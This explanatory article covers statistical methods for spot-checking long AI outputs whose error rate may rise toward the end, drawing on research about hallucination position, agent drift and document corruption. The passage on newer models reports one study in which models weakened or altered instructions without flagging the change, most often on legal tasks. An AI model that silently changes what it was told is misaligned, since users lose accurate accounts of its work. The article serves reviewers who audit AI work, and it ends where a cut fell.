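# How to spot-check long AI outputs when the error rate rises partway through

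## Spot checks, error rates and a worked example

A spot check inspects some of the items in a batch to judge the whole batch. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a standard example from the Second World War, the testing of ammunition. Without any testing, guns might have failed in battle, but testing every bullet would have left none to ship, so inspectors fired a sample.

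People who use AI now face a similar problem with long outputs such as research reports, translations, code, large sets of labels, and the step-by-step records of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). A reviewer who has time to check only a tenth of an output must decide which parts to check, how many checks to make and when to stop. Errors often cluster late in the output or in its harder sections, which affects all three decisions.

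### Why few reviewers check everything

The main reason is the time that checking takes. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had experts verify reports that AI research agents had written on scientific questions. A report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and a hard statement could take hours to check. Building a test set of 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 expert-hours over several rounds of review, or roughly 25 minutes per claim. At that pace, one expert would need more than ten working weeks to check a report of 1,000 claims, and about one week to check 100 of them. Most material is probably quicker to check, since the researchers deliberately chose important and risky sentences.

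Skipping the check can also look efficient. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks more efficient on the timesheet, but whoever later runs into the two wrong figures has to deal with the consequences.

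People presumably decide how much to check by how many errors they expect, so a wrong estimate of the error rate leads them to check the wrong amount. Lijo tested a version of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs with nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. This was a small experiment on one AI model, so it is weak evidence about people.

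Evidence on how office workers check AI outputs is indirect. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, found that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This doesn't show how often they checked the outputs, because the 66% could include both outputs that someone verified line by line and found correct and outputs that nobody checked.

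### Claims and error rates

A *claim* is the unit that a reviewer checks. It is one statement, citation, figure, label or code change that can be right or wrong. "The plant opened in 1987" is a claim, but "The plant has a fascinating history" is not, because no source could show whether it is right or wrong.

The error rate depends on what counts as one claim. Huang and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim and count it as wrong if any part is wrong. Under that rule, a sentence with three dates, one of them wrong, is one error in one claim. A reviewer who counts each date separately records one error in three claims. Either rule works, but rates based on different units are not comparable, so the reviewer should choose the unit before starting. The reviewer should also decide beforehand how to count claims that no source clearly supports or refutes. When Huang and colleagues score automatic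 fact-checkers, they group these claims with contradicted ones as "unsupported". A reviewer who counts them as correct will get a lower error rate from the same text.

Later sections apply all their methods to *the example report*, an invented report of 1,000 claims numbered 1 to 1,000 in reading order. Six of the first 600 claims are wrong, and so are 32 of the last 400. The reviewer has time to check 100 claims and doesn't know how many are wrong or where they are.

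Its *overall error rate*, the share of all its claims that are wrong, is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%. A *local error rate* is the share of claims within one part that are wrong. Here it is 1% in the first 600 claims and 8% in the last 400. The overall rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of claims in each part, and it isn't close to either.

### Random samples, bias and chance

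In a *random sample*, chance alone determines which claims are chosen, and each claim in the document is equally likely to be picked. The reviewer numbers the claims from 1 to 1,000 and has a computer draw 100 different numbers. Opening the document at places that feel arbitrary doesn't produce a random sample, because people tend to land on some kinds of passage more than others.

The error rate in a sample can differ from the true one for two quite different reasons.

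*Chance variation* is the difference between random samples drawn from the same report. A random sample of 100 claims from the example report contains 3.8 errors on average. About 83% of samples contain between two and six errors, and about 9% contain one or none. So one reviewer might estimate an error rate of 2% and another 6%, from the same report and with the same method. A larger sample reduces this variation.

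*Bias* is an error in the estimate that goes in the same direction every time because of how the reviewer picks the claims. Suppose the reviewer takes all 100 checks from the first 600 claims of the example report, as people who read from the start tend to do. On average, the reviewer will find one error and estimate a rate of 1%. Checking all 600 would remove the chance variation, but the result would be exactly 1%, still far below the report's overall rate of 3.8%.

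*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, distinguishes between "sampling risk" and "nonsampling risk". Sampling risk is the possibility that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a full check. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including the possibility that an auditor examines a misstatement and fails to recognise it. All the arithmetic in this section optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the claims checked.

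*LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) reports a real spot check of the same size as the one in the example. An AI model labelled what the characters do in the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, software drew 100 of the labels at random, and a person rated 95 of them correct, 4 questionable and 1 incorrect. Rosenbusch gives a range of 0 to 5% for the incorrect share, so the true rate could plausibly be several times the 1% seen in the sample. No sample of the labels, however large, could reveal behaviour that the model had failed to label. The PCAOB likewise notes that an auditor cannot find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. Sampling the claims in an AI report can expose false statements, but not the omission of a study that the report should have cited.

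### How many, whether to accept, and where

"Is this document any good?" runs together three questions, and a sample that suits one of them may be poor for another.

A random sample from the whole document is the natural way to estimate how many errors it contains. Four errors in 100 checks suggest about 40 in 1,000 claims, give or take the chance variation described above. Each additional check improves the estimate, and there is no natural stopping point.

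Deciding whether to accept the document is a narrower job than estimating its error rate. NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling, the factory method for this decision, is to judge whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. The reviewer needs to fix two things in advance, a limit on the error rate and a rule such as "reject if the sample contains more than two errors". A reviewer can reject a very bad document long before they have a good estimate of its error rate. If the third error turns up on the twentieth check, the reviewer can already reject the document under this rule, though twenty checks give little indication of whether the true rate is 8% or 25%.

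To find the bad part, a reviewer has to check every part, with enough checks in each to compare them. A modest random sample of 100 checks gives each stretch of 100 claims in the example report only about ten. Ten checks of a late stretch with eight wrong claims will find no errors more than four times out of ten. A reviewer who scanned the results for the worst stretch could easily pick the wrong one, or conclude that a bad one was fine. If the reviewer already suspects the second half, for example, the same 100 checks are much more informative, because they compare two large parts instead of ten small ones.

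### What a clean sample rules out

If the reviewer checks a random sample and finds no errors, the estimated error rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. A more useful figure is the *upper bound*, the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level, here 95%.

The derivation is short. Let p be the error rate. A claim drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such claims are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. (This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the document.) The higher p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

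(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. With 100 clean checks, the exact bound is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%. With 20 clean checks, the bound is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and presented it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no serious complications. None of the published series Eypasch examined included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

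The 95% means that if the true error rate were above the 3% bound, a random sample of 100 would come back clean less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this document's error rate is below 3%, because that chance also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand. In the example report, where the true rate is 3.8%, 100 random checks come back clean about 1.7% of the time, and the reviewer would then wrongly put the upper bound at 3%.

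The bound also limits a rate, and the same rate means more errors in a longer document. Three per cent is 30 errors in 1,000 claims and 300 in 10,000. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, take up the stricter question of whether a document that passes a partial check contains any errors at all. If f of N claims are false, the chance that n random checks miss every one of them is

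C(N − f, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In their example a document has 40 claims, 2 of them false, and the reviewer checks 5. By the formula it passes 76% of the time. If the reviewer had thought beforehand that a flawless document and one with two false claims were equally likely, a pass should raise the chance of a flawless one only from 50% to about 57%. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern on documents that they assembled from claims of known truth, with random checks and a checker that never erred, so real reviews may well go worse.

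Random sampling is useful for estimating error rates, but it is a bad way to catch an error in the one figure a decision depends on. If one of 1,000 claims is false, 100 random checks will miss it 90% of the time. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine critical items individually and sample from the rest. A reviewer of an AI report can do the same, but any bound on the error rate from the sample then applies only to the rest.

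An upper bound on the error rate applies only to the part of the output that was randomly sampled. If 100 claims drawn at random from the first 600 are all correct, they support an upper bound of about 3% for those 600. They support no bound for the last 400, because those claims could all be wrong without affecting the sample.

### Two reports with the same error rate

Compare the example report with another that has the same 38 errors in 1,000 claims but spreads them evenly.

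| | Wrong in claims 1–600 | Wrong in claims 601–1,000 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example report | 6 (1%) | 32 (8%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| Even report | 23 (3.8%) | 15 (3.8%) | 38 (3.8%) |

The error count from a random sample of the whole document cannot distinguish the two reports, because every claim is equally likely to be selected regardless of its position. Both reports average 3.8 errors per 100 checks, with the same chance variation. The positions of the errors provide some information if the reviewer records them.

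The difference hardly matters to some users. An editor whose contract limits the overall error rate will treat the reports alike, and so will a researcher who only needs a total over 1,000 labels.

It matters a good deal to someone who relies on one part. Suppose a manager uses ten claims from the last 400, where a report might keep its cost tables or recommendations. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 57% in the example report and 32% in the even one. For ten claims from the first 600 of the example report, the chance is about 10%, so a colleague who uses only the opening chapters could reasonably call the same document reliable.

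Where the errors fall also matters to whoever has to repair the document. An editor who has time to recheck 400 claims in full and chooses the last 400 would catch 32 of the 38 errors in the example report, but 15 in the report whose errors are spread evenly.

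## Where errors fall in long AI outputs

Real outputs can resemble either of these two reports or go wrong in ways that neither shows. Four patterns are worth distinguishing, because a sampling plan that works well for one may work badly for another.

With a *rising local error rate*, late claims are more likely to be wrong than early ones, as in the example report. *Accumulating damage* comes from repeated revision. Each time an AI edits the document, it breaks a few correct claims, which may be anywhere in the text, so the total number of errors grows with the number of edits. Errors can also cluster in *hard sections*, such as cost tables or legal terms, wherever those appear. In a *burst*, a single failure makes many claims wrong at once and leaves the rest of the document unaffected.

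The patterns can look alike. A report that puts its hardest section last will show a rising error rate even if the AI did not get worse along the way. Most published figures are also averages over many documents, which obscures the patterns in individual ones. If a hundred documents each have a sudden jump in errors at a different place, their average error rate rises smoothly, even though no single document's does.

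### Summaries and biographies

The most direct evidence for a rising rate comes from summaries. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) had four language models summarise Wikipedia articles, cut each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. Every sentence was broken into single facts. Another AI model then compared each fact with the pieces of the source, one at a time, and scored it by its best match, from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. Automatic scoring at least avoids the fatigue that may make human reviewers miss more errors late in a review.

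The table gives the scores for two small open models from 2024 on the shortest and longest sources. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Model and source length | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
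| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last part of Llama's output scored lowest, or tied for lowest, at all eight source lengths that Yang and colleagues tested. Llama's scores also fell towards the end when it summarised research articles and government reports. Mistral's scores showed no consistent fall. The first part of its output scored lowest, or tied for lowest, at six of the eight lengths, so a reviewer who read only the opening would have underestimated the rest.

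A score of 0.61 doesn't mean that 39% of the claims were wrong. Yang and colleagues also checked Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token sources with a tool that looks for errors sentence by sentence, and the summaries scored 86.8% for faithfulness. The five-part scores for the same setting average about 0.70. One possible reason for the gap is that the five-part score uses only the best match in the source, so a correct statement that draws on several passages can score low. If the closing parts of a summary combine passages more often, some of the fall in score isn't due to error. Even at face value, Llama's shortfall from full support grows from 0.24 to 0.39, a factor of about 1.6, which is far less steep than the example report's jump from 1% to 8%.

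In biographies, the error rate can rise much sooner. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of up to about 500 words and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. In one experiment, about 2.9% of the facts in the first sentence were wrong, compared with 8.0% in the second and 9.2% across all the sentences after the first. Most of the rise had happened by the second sentence. An opening sentence tends to give a name, profession and date of birth, which are probably the facts a model is most likely to get right.

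The absolute error rates in these figures are unreliable because the automatic checker's results differed from human judgments on about 11% of facts in a test sample, which is higher than the error rates it was measuring. The comparison between early and late sentences is more reliable, as long as the checker is about as accurate on late sentences as on early ones.

### Long runs of small steps

The records of AI agents can run to hundreds of steps, and an AI might get worse at a step simply because many steps came before it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task whose steps are all about equally difficult. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the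 model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, which separates new mistakes from the consequences of old ones.

In tests of Qwen3 and Gemma3, open models from Alibaba and Google, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. The models answered without any written reasoning. All but the smallest were near-perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

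Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with sets in which a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were near-perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that the model continues the pattern in its history, including a pattern of mistakes.

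Reasoning before answering removed this second effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning first, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may be why. Deleting old turns from the model's view also helped models that don't reason first, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Most current agents reason before they act, so past errors may affect them less. But the experiment's task was adding up numbers from a dictionary, which leaves out most of what makes real agent work hard, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

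The trend can also differ between kinds of claim in the same output. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, the model had to update a running count, add two numbers and flag the record if it had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the chance per step of a first mistake in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The running count never went wrong in 8,000 steps. Copying and adding went wrong at a roughly steady rate of 0.4 to 0.5% per step, although Serval could not rule out a modest increase. A reviewer who pooled all three tasks would see a rise and might wrongly distrust the late sums as much as the late duplicate flags.

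Duplicate errors rose partly because the late steps were harder. A record can't reappear after a gap of 300 steps until at least step 300, so the repeats with the longest gaps all came late. Misses did not become more common for repeats only 5 or 40 steps apart, with 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. False alarms did increase, from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740. But by then there were many more old records to confuse with the new ones, so this increase can't be attributed to position alone.

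### How a constant error rate can look like a rising one

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at every step, independently of the other steps, it gets through 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 400 steps about 2% of the time. The share of flawless runs falls steeply with length, even though the agent's error rate stays constant. Serval points out that a rising error rate can produce a falling curve too. To tell the two apart, one has to count new mistakes per step, as both Serval and Sinha and colleagues did.

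Mistakes that carry forward complicate this. If a running total goes wrong at step 50 and nobody corrects it, every later total is wrong too, even if every later addition is right. Each wrong total is a wrong claim, so the local error rate rises through the record even though the agent keeps making new mistakes at the same rate.

In one version of Serval's experiment, a block of irrelevant text came before each record, and the running count failed in all 20 runs. A correct count had only about a 0.7% chance of going wrong at each step, yet 63% of all lines ended up with a wrong count. This fits a constant error rate quite well, since a 0.7% chance per step over 400 steps, with no repairs, would make about 67% of the lines wrong on average. In a separate test, Serval changed the count by ten partway through, and the model carried the wrong value forward in every run. When each message came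 with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right value within two steps.

The two readings suit different review tasks. To repair such a record, a reviewer should trace the first slip, because correcting it may fix hundreds of lines. But a reviewer who has to rely on the final figures needs to know what share of the lines is wrong, even if only a few slips caused the errors.

### Repeated edits and rare large failures

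The largest of these tests of accumulated damage is DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban, Schnabel and Neville published in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code, and relies on edits that can be undone. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in a fresh session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. After each round trip, software compares the result with the original and scores it out of 100. The scoring rules are specific to each kind of document, so a recipe loses points for a changed quantity but not for reordered ingredients.

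Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. On average the models lost half of the content. The three best lost about a quarter:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure | Share of damage from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
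| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |

In individual runs, a typical document came through most round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one of them, even though the averages declined slowly and steadily. Losses of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of all the damage across the 19 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than six runs in ten had no loss that large.

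This is the best evidence for bursts, but the benchmark score, which identifies the round trip where the damage happened, doesn't show where in the document the damage is. A botched merge might wreck one table or scatter small errors over every page. A random sample of claims works well for scattered errors. Since the damage could also be confined to one table, a reviewer who finds one wrong entry should check the entries around it.

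Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four OpenAI models, and the losses did not speed up. GPT 5.4 lost about 34 points over the first 50 edits and 7.5 over the next 50. A damaged document has less left to lose, which could explain part of this slowdown but not all of it. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip. If it had lost 5.7% of what remained in each of the main test's ten round trips, it would have kept about 56% of the content, but it kept 71.5%.

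Differences between documents probably explain part of this. In the main test, 42.5% of GPT 5.4's runs had a large failure within the first ten edits. Of the runs that didn't, only about 22% had one in the next ten. Presumably the more fragile documents failed early, leaving mostly sturdier ones. The longer test also repeated the same few edits, which may have made later rounds easier.

A large total loss after 20 edits can build up even if every edit is equally risky and the errors are spread evenly through the document. Suppose a report starts with 1,000 correct claims, and each revision spoils a random 1% of those still right. After 20 revisions, about 18% of the claims are wrong, but the first hundred are on average as accurate as the last hundred. A reviewer of this report would lose nothing by starting from page one. It would be more useful to know how many times an AI has rewritten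 the file, and to keep the original for comparison.

Comparing the final document with the original also helps catch deletions. Weaker models mostly lost content by deleting it, whereas the best ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. Sampling claims from the final document can catch errors in the content that remains but not deletions, just as it can't reveal a missing study.

Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark behind these figures as a stress test with little human oversight between steps. It argues that verification loops and specialised tools can reduce the damage in real products. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such products, and the note gives no measurements of how much these safeguards help. In the original experiments, basic tools for running code and editing files made the results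 slightly worse.

### Hard sections

Results in the same benchmark differed greatly by kind of content. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models kept Python code essentially intact, and Microsoft puts the average loss on Python at under 1%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the researchers' 98% threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models did better on code and on highly structured or repetitive documents than on ordinary prose such as recipes and fiction. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, went wrong more often than local changes.

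Error rates in much newer models also vary by subject. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 145 business tasks in 12 areas and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without flagging the change. Two Claude models did this in 36% of cases overall and in 71% of legal tasks. The other 13 models together did it in 6% of cases overall, 20% of legal tasks and 5% of one set of human resources tasks. These figures are rough because each area had only about a dozen prompts. A reviewer who only checked a contract's facts against outside sources might miss an unflagged change to something as important as the payment terms.

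AlShikh compared separate prompts, and Laban and colleagues compared separate documents, so neither study directly measured how errors are spread across the sections of one report. Still, differences this large would probably persist if the same kinds of content appeared in a single report. In an audit of clinical notes, for instance, accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category of information.

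Hard material often comes late in a report, so a reviewer who finds more errors in the second half can't tell from that alone whether position or content is to blame. To separate the two, the reviewer can compare similar items from different parts of the report, such as dates in chapter one and dates in chapter nine. Serval's short-gap repeats are a comparison of this kind, and the apparent effect of position disappeared in them.

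### Why errors come late

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when it produces the next word. The idea is that as a summary grows, the model attends more to what it has already written and less to the source, so the summary drifts from the source. They found that Llama placed nearly four times as much attention on the last sentence of its summaries as on the first or middle one. Mistral, whose scores did not fall consistently, spread its attention about equally across the three.

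This is suggestive, but the correlation rests mainly on a contrast between two models that differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues did not change attention alone. The remedies they tried don't settle the matter either. The most effective, summarising the source in chunks and merging the results, raised the last part's score from 0.64 to 0.75 and nearly closed the gap with the other parts. That could work by keeping attention on the source, but it also gives the model shorter texts to write. Another method improved three of the first four parts by more than 0.04 each but left the last part at 0.64, so the average rose and the fall at the end became steeper.

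Some of the fall might have occurred because summaries tend to put the main points first. Yang and colleagues checked this against human-written summaries of news stories. Support scores for the human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while Llama's kept falling, so the summary format is unlikely to explain all of the fall.

For biographies, Zhao and colleagues found better evidence for a simpler cause: the model runs out of facts it can reliably state. They tested this against two other explanations, one of which was that length itself causes errors. To test the effect of length, they had GPT-4o write a 200-word section about a person's career after an earlier section of varying length. Accuracy in the career section stayed at about 92 to 93%, whether the earlier section had 100 words or more than 400. They then compared biographies with 400 words on one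 topic to biographies with 200 words on each of two topics. The error rate was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher in the single-topic biographies.

If running out of facts is the main cause, errors in a long report with many sections should become more common towards the end of each section and drop back when a new topic begins, rather than rise steadily from start to finish. This is a prediction, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test a document with many sections. Systems that search for sources while they write should depend less on the model's memory, but they can presumably run out of good sources too.

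Experiments with images suggest the same. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, studied three models from 2023 that describe pictures. The models tended to mention nonexistent objects late in their descriptions. These errors came earlier when the researchers cropped each picture to about a third of its area. They also came earlier when the prompt included two sentences about the picture and asked for other details, and the more the prompt revealed, the earlier they came. Both changes leave the model with fewer real objects to mention. The models are old and the type of error is narrow, but the result is evidence against any fixed rule that the opening is safe. Even a short section could go wrong almost from its first line if there is little to say about its subject.

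The other rival explanation is that one error leads to the next. Zhao and colleagues found little sign that errors spread far. When they made a detail in the first sentence of a biography false, the accuracy of the second sentence fell by half a percentage point, and the accuracy of the later sentences as a whole did not fall. A fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one just before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but they found no link between facts further apart.

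An experiment by Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, only appears to contradict this. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated something false and then built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But the improvement may not have come from making the fact correct, because replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. With the different wrong fact, 61% of answers had no later error, against 55% with the correct fact, a difference that could easily be chance.

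So the truth of the first fact made no detectable difference. The models mostly didn't know the subject, since they answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when each was asked again separately. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may break a chain of elaboration, or that some of the later errors were separate inventions that a new beginning avoided. The selection of answers probably matters too, because in all 111 the model had built on its mistake, so nearly any fresh continuation was likely to look better than the original.

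For text that an AI writes in one go, this suggests that a reviewer who finds an error should check the claims right next to it, especially those that depend on it, but should infer little from it about claims several pages later. In agent records, however, a wrong value can pass from step to step until someone corrects it.

### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are old as of December 2026. Yang and colleagues used small models from 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Sinha and colleagues used models that were current in 2025. DELEGATE-52 is more recent, but it also shows how quickly such results go out of date. After 20 edits, GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, while GPT 5.4, which Laban and colleagues place 16 months later, kept 71.5%. AlShikh's tests in December 2026 include even newer models, but they cover instructions that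 a model overrides and give no information about position.

None of these studies measured the error rate from beginning to end of a long report by one of the latest models. The overall rate has very likely fallen, but it is harder to guess whether the remaining errors are spread more evenly. Better models might stop making the easy early errors first, which would sharpen the contrast with the hard or late parts. In DELEGATE-52, the stronger models had fewer large failures, but those failures still made up more than 80% of the damage for the three best models.

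The eightfold jump in the example report is therefore an assumption, and a fairly severe one. Only Serval's duplicate errors rose by a comparable factor, and they were a single kind of error in a small model from 2025. A reviewer of a new report should check for a late rise rather than assume one. The reviewer should also record the position and type of every claim checked, including the correct ones, because calculating the error rate for any part requires counting both correct and incorrect claims.

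## Why checking from the beginning underestimates the error rate

A reviewer who starts on page one and stops when time runs out is doing a *front-loaded review*. So is one who goes through the whole document but gives the opening more attention. If errors become more common towards the end, both will usually get too low an error rate. The argument has three premises:

1. Later claims are wrong more often than early ones.
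2. Reviewers check early claims more than late ones.
3. Reviewers take the error rate among the claims they checked as the rate for the whole document.

In the example report, someone who checks only the first 100 claims will tend to find about 1% wrong instead of 3.8%.

That reviewer is also about twenty times as likely to get a misleading clean result as one who checks a random sample. If the six errors in the first 600 claims are scattered at random, the first 100 claims contain none of them about a third of the time, while a random sample of 100 is error-free only 1.7% of the time.

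The evidence for a late rise is mixed, since Llama's summaries got worse towards the end and Mistral's did not. A checker can avoid applying the early error rate to the whole report by saying "I checked the first 100 claims and one was wrong", which is accurate and implies nothing about the other 900. But a manager who hears "one error in 100 checks" will probably assume it describes the whole report.

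### The bias formula

Surveys have the same problem when people choose whether to respond. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives a formula for the bias that also applies directly to claims in an AI output.

For each claim, let c be the chance that the reviewer checks it, and let w be 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right. The number of errors the reviewer can expect to find is the sum of c × w over all claims, and the expected number of checks is the sum of c. Dividing the expected errors by the expected checks gives the error rate that the reviewer will find on average:

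rate found = mean(c × w) / mean(c).

The true rate is mean(w). Subtracting it leaves

bias = [mean(c × w) − mean(c) × mean(w)] / mean(c).

The part in square brackets is the *covariance* between a claim's chance of being checked and its being wrong. It is negative if the reviewer is less likely to check wrong claims than right ones, and zero if the reviewer is equally likely to check both. The bias is this covariance divided by the average chance of being checked. The formula is exact for a reviewer who makes a fixed number of checks, but approximate for surveys, because nobody knows in advance how many people will answer.

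The reviewer checks the first 100 of the example report's 1,000 claims, so mean(c) is 0.1. On average, one claim is both checked and wrong, so mean(c × w) is 0.001. The covariance is 0.001 − 0.1 × 0.038 = −0.0028. Dividing that by 0.1 gives a bias of −0.028, so the reviewer's estimate is 2.8 percentage points too low on average.

When a document has just two parts, each with its own error rate, the formula becomes simpler:

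bias = (late rate − early rate) × (late share of checks − late share of claims).

In the example report, the error rate is 7 percentage points higher in the late part, which contains 40% of the claims. A reviewer who checks no late claims therefore underestimates the overall error rate by 2.8 points on average, since the bias is 7 × (0 − 0.4) = −2.8. If 20 of 100 checks are late, the bias is −1.4 points and the reviewer's estimate averages 2.4%. If 40 are late, there is no bias.

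The bias also depends on how steeply the error rate rises. Suppose instead that 3% of the first 600 claims were wrong and 5% of the last 400. The overall rate would still be 3.8%, but checking only early claims would understate it by just 0.8 points, which is less than the typical chance error in a random sample of 100. The error rate in Llama's long summaries rises about as steeply, so front-loading the checks may bias the estimate only modestly in many real documents.

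A reviewer who favours the opening doesn't necessarily underestimate the error rate. Many people read the introduction and conclusion but skip the middle. A reviewer who checks the first 50 and last 50 claims of the example report will find 4.5 errors on average, which slightly overestimates the error rate. The same habit would entirely miss a hard section in the middle.

### Why more checking doesn't help

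Checking more claims doesn't reduce the underestimate if the extra checks stay in the early part. Going from 100 claims to 600 multiplies both the covariance and the average chance of being checked by six, so their ratio stays the same.

For the example report, the table compares reading in order with reading random samples of the same size. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimates from repeated random samples.

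| Claims checked | Average rate found, reading in order | Shortfall from 3.8% | Typical error of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 600 | 1.0% | 2.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 700 | 2.0% | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 900 | 3.3% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

With 100 checks, a random sample isn't dramatically better than checking from the beginning, though it can overestimate as well as underestimate the error rate. With 600, it is far better. Checking the first 600 claims estimates the overall rate no better than checking 45 at random, which has a typical error of 2.8 points.

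As the reviewer checks more claims from the beginning, they also become more confident in the low estimate. If they treat the first 100 claims as a random sample and find one error, their upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7%, which is still above the true rate. If they find six errors in the first 600, the upper bound falls to about 2%, which is below the true rate.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it in surveys. Meng estimates that answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

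Meng also gives a stronger version of the bias formula. It replaces each claim's chance of being checked with 1 if the claim was checked and 0 if it wasn't. The formula then gives the actual error of a single estimate rather than an average over many. It holds however the reviewer chose the claims, as long as the reviewer judged them correctly.

Reviewers can easily bring the bias back by accident. Suppose a computer draws 100 random claims, and the reviewer sorts them into reading order to avoid jumping around. If time runs out after 60 checks, nearly all of those 60 will be from the first 600 claims, and the reviewer will find an error rate of little more than 1%. Checking claims in the order the computer drew them is safer, because the first 60 are then a random sample too.

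### Do reviewers check early claims more?

No study appears to have recorded which claims people check in long AI-written documents and compared the error rate they report with the true one. The closest evidence comes from code review, in which developers inspect each other's changes to a program before accepting them. On sites such as GitHub, a developer submits the changes as a *pull request*, and the reviewer sees the changed files in alphabetical order.

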